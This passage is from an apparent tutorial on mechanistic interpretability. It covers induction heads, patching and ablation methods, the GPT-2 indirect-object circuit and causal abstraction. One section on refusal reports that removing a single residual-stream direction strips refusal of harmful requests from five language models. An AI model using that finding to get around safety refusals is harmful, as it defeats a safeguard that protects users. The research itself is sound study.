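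- **Record:** at each position, the previous-token head writes down the token at the position before it.
- **Match:** for each position, the induction head compares this record with the current token, which is the last "A". The match is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise.
- **Attention:** the attention to each position is its match divided by the total number of matches.
- **Copying:** the induction head raises the score of each possible next token by the total attention to positions that hold that token.

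| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | A | B |
| Match with the current token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention from position 5 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |

Positions 2 and 4 both hold "B", so "B" gets a boost of 1 and "A" gets no boost. A real head also places a little attention on the other positions, and the boost depends on the size of the weights.

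These functions differ slightly from Saphra and Wiegreffe's description, in which some heads pick out an earlier "A". The previous-token head does the same thing at every position, whatever the current token is, and the induction head links the two "B"s directly, without first picking out an "A".

This also explains why the mechanism needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a "B" and a later "A" initially share no information. A single head could match the last "A" with the earlier ones, but it could only copy another "A" from those positions. Once the record exists, the "B" positions contain something that the last "A" can match.

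Because these are functions, they also cover cases that no text would produce. Suppose a researcher overwrites the record at position 3 with "A", although the token before it is "B". Positions 2, 3 and 4 then all match, and each gets a third of the attention. The boost for "B" should fall to two thirds, and "A" should get one third. For the text "ABACA", the functions give "B" and "C" equal boosts. A real model might boost the more recent one more, in which case the attention function is too simple and should include position.

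The same mechanism has looser versions that use other variables, which a description in terms of tokens would miss. Luger and colleagues found a head that matches rhymes. From the word "gleam" at the end of a line, it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, and then promotes another line break. The head matches sounds instead of tokens, but the copying function is the same as before. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

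### How good the evidence is

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads do much more than repeat short patterns, and proposed that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from earlier text without any change to its weights. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, the paper defined induction heads by their copying behaviour and then tried to show that they match the mechanism found in small models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the 2022 paper's evidence for large models primarily behavioural. This matters because a head could copy in the right places without using a record of previous tokens.

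More recently, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, whereas zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of that model must be able to do some of the prediction.

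The two-head account may also leave out an important component in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with high induction scores in all eight of the small models it tested. In one of them, Pythia-70m, removing the strongest such head lowered a measure of in-context copying by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The idealised mechanism doesn't use an MLP, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found MLPs neither necessary nor useful in a tiny transformer trained only on this kind of task. The larger drop in Pythia-70m could mean that the MLP contributes to induction, or only that removing it disrupts all later computation.

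Evidence for the recording step is thinner. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and nine from OLMo 1B. Accuracy on an artificial induction task fell to zero in both models, as expected if induction heads depend on the record, and removing comparable random heads caused no such drop. But accuracy was only 4.05% and 1.00% before the removal, so the drop is weak evidence.

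*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied another kind of language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In these models, one early head records the token to the left and another records the token to the right. Removing either head shifts the prediction towards the answer the other supports. This organisation was the same across six such models, but the heads had different index numbers in each. So "the record of the previous token" is a better variable for comparing networks than "the output of head 3".

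Even if all four functions are right, they cover only part of the path from input to output. They don't explain how the boost for "B" combines with what other components add, or what happens when another component boosts a different token. They also describe the match as being between whole tokens, which is often not the case in large models.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show the rest of the path for a given prompt. The original method replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding their own input. Each node in the graph is a feature active on the prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another.

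To make these contributions simple sums, the method holds the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. In the "ABABA" example, attention would stay at one half for positions 2 and 4, and the graph would show arrows from the two "B"s to the output. These arrows accurately describe what the function did on that prompt, but they don't generalise to other prompts because the graph omits the match function. If the text were "ACACB" instead, the graph's arithmetic would predict "C" from the old attention pattern, while the idealised mechanism would find no match because "B" hasn't occurred before.

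Kamath and colleagues describe a real case of this. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from features for "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it didn't explain why the model attended to that word. By splitting the attention scores into pairs of features, they found two steps that resemble the ones in "ABABA":

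- At the word "Sally", certain heads match a feature for first names with a feature for titles at the word before. They then write a feature that means "the last token was Aunt".
- At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. They copy "Sally" from there, and features for saying "Sally" become active.

The model uses a record of what came before, but the record is partly about what kind of name "Sally" is. When the text has "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", both a literal match and a looser one contribute. The literal match is between a feature for "Mary" and one for "the token after Mary", and the looser match is between features for names of aunts and uncles.

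They tested this on the model itself by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where a chosen group of heads used it to compute attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the attention to "Sally" depends on activations along that feature's direction. However, they had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, and they suspect that other heads normally make up for the missing attention.

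Without such a test, a graph built from transcoders describes a substitute for the model. The substitute is trained to imitate the original MLPs, but it may reach the same result by different steps, like the network that finds |x1 − x2| by subtracting the smaller input from the larger. This risk is smaller with transcoders because they are trained to match each layer's output, not just the final answer. But they may still divide the computation within a layer differently, and their errors can accumulate across layers.

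For the Aunt Sally analysis, Kamath and colleagues relied less on a substitute. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and used gradients to estimate how features in one layer affect features in the next. They had also tried extending the older approach to cover attention, but this led to larger errors, and much of the resulting graph was nodes for whatever the features fail to capture. Gradients only describe small changes, so an arrow in the newer graphs that passes through an MLP may not hold for a different prompt, or even for a large change to the same one.

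## What an intervention shows about a mechanism

An arrow in an attribution graph implies a prediction about what would happen if someone changed the feature at its start. Researchers test that prediction by making the change, and most disagreements are about what the result shows.

### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In the toy network that computes |x1 − x2|, setting h1 to zero on the input (5, 2) changes the output from 3 to 0. Setting h2 to zero changes nothing, because h2 is already zero. The network still needs h2 for other inputs. On (2, 5), setting h2 to zero changes the output from 3 to 0, and setting h1 to zero changes nothing.

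The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero may be an unusual activation, and later components may rely on a unit's typical level, so researchers often use mean ablation, which sets the activation to its average over some set of inputs. Over the 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9, each of the two middle units averages 1.65. On (5, 2), setting h1 to 1.65 lowers the output to 1.65, and setting h2 to 1.65 raises it to 4.65. So h2 makes a difference on this input under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. Both results are correct because the two methods compare h2's activation with different alternatives.

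Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another input. On (7, 1), h1 is 6. If a researcher copies that value into the run on (5, 2), h2 stays at 0 and the output becomes 6, the same as for (7, 1). The whole difference between the two inputs therefore reaches the output through h1.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

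1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP's output, with the saved one.
3. See how far the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the experiment can't detect components that only register the language or the kind of question. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt could reveal the components that register the language. Ablation is less selective because it can disrupt all the information the activation carries.

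### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can go in two directions. In noising, a researcher starts from a run that gives the right answer and inserts activations from one that doesn't, to see which of them break the behaviour. In denoising, they start from the failed run and insert activations from the successful one, to see which of them restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the successful run's activations are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient.

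The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a and b are both 1 in the successful run and both 0 in the failed run, like the two arsonists' matches. The researcher patches only a:

| Mechanism | Noising a | Denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| y = min(a, b), both needed | y falls from 1 to 0 | y stays at 0 |
| y = max(a, b), either enough | y stays at 1 | y rises from 0 to 1 |

Denoising alone would miss both a and b in the first network, and noising alone would miss both in the second. Using both tests avoids this, and the pattern of results also gives some information about how a and b combine.

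Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head did in the successful run. But noising the head shows that it is also necessary.

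### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output directly or through later components. Suppose a component has value a, a later component c doubles it, and the output is a + c. If a is 3, then c is 6 and the output is 9. Setting a to 0 and letting c change in response lowers the output to 0, so the total effect is −9. If the researcher instead holds c at 6, the output falls only to 6. The direct effect is therefore −3, and the other −6 is an indirect effect mediated by c.

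Path patching separates these effects. The researcher saves a's activation from another input, then runs the network on the original input with the other relevant components frozen at their normal values. Only one chosen target receives the saved activation, and everything after that target runs normally. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this as intervening on an arrow in the causal diagram instead of on a variable.

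In a transformer, a component's direct effect on the output is fairly easy to measure because the residual stream is a sum. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream and adding its output from the other run. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

The target can also be another component. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used path patching to show that one late attention head depends strongly on four earlier heads. The attention patterns of the earlier heads suggested that they were induction heads. Ordinary patching would have shown that these four heads mattered, but not that the late head depended on them.

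### Mattering, doing and fitting together

Experiments that change a model's behaviour often establish less than people conclude from them. Hu and colleagues distinguish between a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour), its causal role (the operation it performs), and the organisation of several roles into a mechanism.

Ablating h1 on (5, 2) shows that h1 is relevant to the output, but not that it computes how far x1 exceeds x2, because the output would also have fallen if h1 had stored x1. To distinguish these two accounts, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different outputs. On (9, 6), x1 is different but still exceeds x2 by 3. Copying h1 from that input into the run on (5, 2) leaves the output at 3, as the first account predicts, whereas the patch should have changed the output if h1 stored x1.

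Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation first, then working out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. They use zebra finches to show why this is needed. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits as well, so the initial loss of song doesn't show what the region normally contributes.

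Even a correct list of the components' roles does not show how the components are organised, such as whether the toy network's output unit adds h1 and h2 or returns the larger. To find out, researchers need to change several components, separately and together, and measure the intermediate quantities.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a mouse preparing to move after a delay. Activity in both halves of a motor region predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. So either half can maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one half alone could not have established.

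### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify interpretability claims with Pearl's ladder, which ranks causal questions by the evidence they need. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from a lower rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals:

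| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
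| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence on the second rung. The researchers removed one direction from the residual stream in five language models. This reduced the models' refusal rates on 572 harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Refusal clearly depends on such directions, but these results don't explain how earlier layers recognise a harmful request or how later ones produce a refusal.

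Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third rung because it concerns what would have happened on a particular input without the component. They consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a single activation, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only that activation changed. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful" is harder to verify, because the researcher first has to decide which activations represent harmfulness and what to hold fixed while changing them.

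Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method established, for example by writing of "the circuit" after showing only that patching some components changed the behaviour. This was a pilot study, and it depended on assigning verbs like "encodes" to a rung, although some authors may use them loosely. Papers can avoid overclaiming by stating which quantity an experiment measures, which interventions it covers, and which rival explanations would have given the same result.

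### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The model is very small by current standards, but researchers still use this case to test new methods.

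Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affected the scores, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about who is who. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
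|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record the first "John" at the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
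| Backup name movers | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Some of these roles have better support than others. The S-inhibition heads might receive the repeated name itself or only its position. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, using sentences with altered position information. This produced at least 88% of the fall in score difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the role of these two classes of heads, as well as their relevance, because it shows that they mainly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how the induction heads produce this signal.

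They then scored the circuit on three criteria. To test what they call faithfulness, which concerns only behaviour, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. To test minimality, they checked that each head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value in some setting.

The completeness test removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two scores as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's original score, closer than the larger circuit, but was less complete. A good faithfulness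 score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

The account also depends on MLPs that it doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left them intact, but also found that removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

One prediction did succeed outside the original sentences. If the model finds the right name by picking the one that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

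### When later components compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the score difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads copied the right name instead. A researcher who measured only the total effect would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Without compensation, removing a layer of attention heads should lower the answer's score by at least that layer's direct contribution, and possibly by more if later layers depended on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In their examples,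 a later attention layer contributed more than usual, while some later MLPs that normally lowered the score lowered it less.

The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' figure of about 70%. If a head directly adds 10 to the right answer's score, later components might add 7 when it is removed, so the score falls by only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found partial compensation for many heads in later layers.

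The later mechanisms may nonetheless be unchanged. For example, a component that adds 0.7 for every point by which the score falls short of 10 computes the same function before and after the ablation, but receives a different input. The parts can still be modular in Woodward's sense. Ablation measures the effect of removing a part and letting the others respond, which may differ greatly from what the part was contributing.

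One remedy is to report the direct effect alongside the total effect. Another is to remove suspected backups together with the main component, as the mouse experimenters did when they silenced both halves of the motor region. Neither will find every backup, since a model has too many combinations of components to try.

### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers who study the same behaviour also have to choose what to insert, how to measure the effect and how large a circuit to report. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much such choices matter for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. He varied the search method, the kind of ablation, the replacement prompts, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. He took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run.

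This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it was mostly in and how many components it involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in many components in the early layers. The next most common (28.5%) placed it in a few components in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

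Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among the circuits, 2,492 had just 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000, and a 10-connection circuit can share at most 0.1% of the combined connections with a 10,000-connection one. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, so a careful analyst would probably have rejected many of the small circuits. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were mainly involved, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same size. The search methods therefore find something real, but two competent analysts could easily report different layers. Whether the same holds for other models and tasks is unknown.

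Standardising one choice would not be enough, because even fixing the performance measure, which made the most difference, lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Mahale is concerned with companies that might use circuits in the technical documentation EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. He proposes that they list every defensible combination of choices and report how many lead to the same statement. A regulator could then require, say, 80% agreement without deciding which choices are best.

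Comparing two circuits also involves choices that can affect the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from models trained to predict steps in simple proofs. Two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule chose the top ten. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, so the apparent agreement had come largely from the rule. They recommend that researchers specify which kind of circuit they report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

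Such details can also explain why published accounts conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods whose results could not be compared directly. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can keep adding replications, criticisms and negative results after publication, and turn what they learn into guidelines. Some guidelines are already clear, such as patching with several sets of prompts and running the same method on a random model.

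### What a finite number of experiments can establish

Even if everyone agreed on the choices, nobody could test every prompt. A researcher who reports that a circuit works on 95% of prompts has usually tested only a sample, and may have stopped testing when the result looked good or reported only the best of the many circuits they tried.

Asiaee deals with this by first specifying the population of inputs and interventions the claim covers, then computing a confidence interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks it. For a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit, he measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name returned when he restored those heads in a failed run. After 102 tests, he could certify an average of at least 90%, and after 357, at least 95%.

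A certificate of this kind doesn't pick out one circuit, since three name movers alone passed the 90% mark after 110 tests. The certificate also holds only for the stated interventions. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a version that kept half the units in one layer. The two agreed in 99% of tests when he swapped each retained unit's activation with a probability of 10%, but in only 69% when he raised the probability to 50%. He therefore recommends reporting results for both mild and severe interventions. As he acknowledges, his method gives a reliable estimate of a score but can't establish that the score measures the right thing.

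Experiments can settle only some claims about a mechanism, and He and colleagues study which ones and how many trials they require. The answer depends on D, the average amount of evidence that one trial of the best available experiment provides against a rival mechanism. The rival is the one most like the real mechanism among those that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. For example, D is zero for someone who sees only the toy network's inputs and outputs and wants to rule out a network that subtracts the smaller input from the larger. If D is positive, an experiment that is sure to certify the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. With a 5% risk and D = 0.01, the minimum average is about 300 trials.

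D can be small even when the claim looks safe. For a claim that some set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%, so halving the gap quadruples the number of prompts. Judging the claim directly from the success rates in a sample is risky near the threshold. When the best set of heads fell short by half a percentage point, this method wrongly concluded 38% of the time that some set had passed, using 100 prompts. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%.

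He and colleagues tested their method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the experiment, they wrote down each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and in 89% of these cases the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. That number depended heavily on how a claim was worded. Certifying that at most three heads are enough only requires finding one set of three that works, but certifying that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. The pairs alone took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

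Three models from one family all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest and the largest needed exactly three heads to carry the answer, while the middle one needed two. In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that three heads are enough for the indirect-object task, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26. These two results are compatible because He and colleagues copied the heads' outputs at the last token from a run on another prompt, in which earlier heads had already identified the repeated name. The three heads can therefore carry the answer to the output, but they depend on other heads to find it.

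## Mechanisms at a higher level of description

Each of the 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit turns long vectors into other long vectors. Describing a head as detecting a repeated name replaces those vectors with a variable that is true if the name has occurred before and false otherwise. Most explanations of networks simplify in a similar way. The network's causal model is too large to follow, so a researcher writes down one with a few variables and claims that the network implements it.

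That claim is true only if the simpler model matches the network in the effects of interventions as well as in outputs. Causal abstraction is the theory of what this match requires.

### Translating interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models can both describe the same system. Their condition, exact transformation, uses two translations. One, τ, turns a total setting of the detailed model L into a total setting of the simpler model H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates:

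τ(solution of L under i) = solution of H under ω(i)

A simpler model is consistent with a detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simpler model. For example, assembly code describes what a computer's hardware does to bits of memory in less detail but with full precision. Many simpler models may pass this test for the same system, and Rubenstein and colleagues give no rule for choosing among them.

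Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought exact transformation too flexible because it doesn't connect a variable of the simpler model to any particular part of the detailed one. They proposed a series of stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, which divides the detailed model's variables into separate groups. Each variable of the simpler model has its own group, which alone determines its value, and the simpler model may ignore one leftover group. They conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, their second-strictest definition always produces such groups, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples.

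Geiger and colleagues adapted constructive abstraction to neural networks. Their alignment map specifies which activations belong to each variable of the simpler model and what value those activations represent. Beckers and Halpern require this map to be defined for every setting of the activations, whereas Geiger and colleagues allow it to be undefined for some.

### One variable in place of two

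The toy network computes h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2. A simpler model of it has one variable in the middle:

- S = x1 − x2
- y = |S|

The obvious alignment map computes S from the network's activations as h1 − h2. On (5, 2), the activations are 3 and 0, so S is 3. On (2, 5), they are 0 and 3, so S is −3. The map gives the correct value of S for every input.

We can test the simpler model with an interchange intervention, which sets a variable on one input (the base) to the value it takes on another (the source). In the network, this is ordinary activation patching. The difference is that the researcher makes the matching change in the simpler model and compares the outputs. With (2, 5) as the base and (7, 1) as the source:

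| Copied from the source | h1 and h2 | Network's output | S, read as h1 − h2 | Simpler model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Both units | 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| h1 alone | 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Copying both units gives 6 in both models. Copying h1 alone leaves the units at 6 and 3, a combination that no input produces, and the network returns 9 where the simpler model predicts 3. The equation y = |S| therefore does not hold for every setting of the two units, but it does hold for every setting that some input produces, because one unit is then zero and their sum equals the size of their difference. So anyone who says that a network implements a simpler model also has to say which settings the claim covers.

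Geiger and colleagues cover only settings that some input produces. They run the network and the simpler model on the same inputs, and treat the activations on each input as representing the value the simpler model's variable has on that input. The researcher only needs to specify how the inputs correspond and which activations belong to which variable.

We could instead choose an alignment map that covers more activations, by defining S as the sum of the two units, with a minus sign if h2 is larger. This agrees with h1 − h2 on every input, so running the network on more inputs would not tell us which definition to prefer. But when h1 is set to 6 and h2 to 3, the new definition gives S = 9, and the simpler model then gives the right output, as it does for any activations that aren't negative.

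The test does exclude the rival account in which the toy network subtracts the smaller input from the larger. That account needs a variable for the larger input, which is 5 for (5, 2) and 7 for (7, 4). But both pairs give the activations 3 and 0, so the same activations would have to stand for two different values. Geiger and colleagues note that when this happens, the abstraction does not hold for that alignment.

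On the other hand, y = |S| would still be an abstraction if the output unit returned the larger of h1 and h2 instead of their sum. The simpler model doesn't specify how the output unit combines the two activations, so this isn't a flaw in it.

### Dropping and merging

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment can be broken down into three operations:

- **Dropping variables** connects the causes of the dropped variables directly to their effects.
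- **Merging variables** turns a group of variables into one, whose value is the whole list of the old values.
- **Merging values** treats several values of a variable as the same.

In the toy network, we merge h1 and h2 into one variable, S, and then rename its values, so that (3, 0) becomes S = 3 and (0, 3) becomes S = −3. Each pair that inputs produce gets a different value of S, so this loses no information about h1 and h2.

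Merging a variable's values can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better.

But abstraction can also go too far. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds a third unit, h3 = x1 + x2, to h1 and h2, and outputs half the sum of all three, which is the larger input when both are positive. They drop h3 and merge h1 and h2 into a single variable that records only whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting model compares the inputs and returns the larger one.

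They call this a constructive abstraction of the network, but it doesn't seem to meet their own definition. If we copy h1 and h2 from the run on (7, 1) into the run on (2, 5), the three units are 6, 0 and 7, so the network returns 6.5. In the simpler model, the copied value is "x1 is at least as large", so the model returns x1, which is 2. The size of the difference, which h1 and h2 carry, affects the network's output, but merging their values discarded it. The simpler model gives the right output for every input as long as nobody intervenes on its middle variable.

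### Interchange intervention accuracy

One can check every case in a small enough network, as Geiger and colleagues did for their handmade network that compares two pairs of shapes. Each of the four places can hold one of three shapes, so the network has 81 possible inputs. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the simpler model's two middle variables. The network and the simpler model agreed in all of these cases.

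Trained networks rarely match a simpler model perfectly, so researchers report the proportion of interchange interventions on which the two agree. If N is the network, H the simpler model, X one of its variables and D a set of base–source pairs (b, s), then:

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[N(b, with X's activations from s) = H(b, with X from s)]

The sum runs over all pairs in D, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy.

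If x1 and x2 in the toy network are again whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 100 possible inputs and 10,000 pairs of inputs. The accuracy is 100% if S is assigned to both units, but 33.1% if it is assigned to h1 alone. It falls because the outputs then agree only in the 3,025 pairs where x1 is at least as large as x2 in both inputs, and in the 285 pairs where x2 is larger in both and the difference is the same.

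If each input served only as its own source, the measure would be the same as ordinary accuracy, because copying an activation onto itself changes nothing. The measure compares only final outputs, so a score means little unless we know how often the outputs would agree anyway. On a task with equal numbers of true and false answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### Changing the coordinates

So far, each variable has had its own group of neurons, which is impossible when variables share neurons, as "French" and "question" did in the earlier two-unit example. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two middle units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

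- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. The simpler model has one variable for each input and returns "true" if both are 1. If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we copy the first input's variable from the source into the base, both variables are 1 and the simpler model returns "true".

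| Run | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with h1 copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Copying h1 gives the wrong answer because each unit depends on both inputs. Rotating the activations back separates the inputs: 0.94 × h1 + 0.34 × h2 equals x1, and 0.94 × h2 − 0.34 × h1 equals x2. If we compute these two coordinates, copy the one for x1, and convert the result back into activations, the network answers "true" as predicted. So the mismatch came from the choice of coordinates, and the network does implement the simpler model.

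### Distributed alignment search

In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by trial and error:

1. Choose a simpler model, a place in the network, and the number of coordinates to reserve for each variable.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activations at that place.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
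4. In the base's rotated activations, replace the coordinates reserved for the variable with the source's. Keep the rest.
5. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its calculation.
6. Make the matching change in the simpler model and compare the two outputs.
7. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the simpler model's, then repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights and the simpler model stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. Step 4 is an interventional rather than a hard intervention because it keeps part of the base's activation. The researcher still has to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes that choice by learning the number along with the rotation.

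The search optimises the same agreement that researchers then report, so the reported score is the best one it found among rotations. To interpret that score, readers need to know how well the same search does with rival models and on a network that can't do the task.

### Equality and entailment

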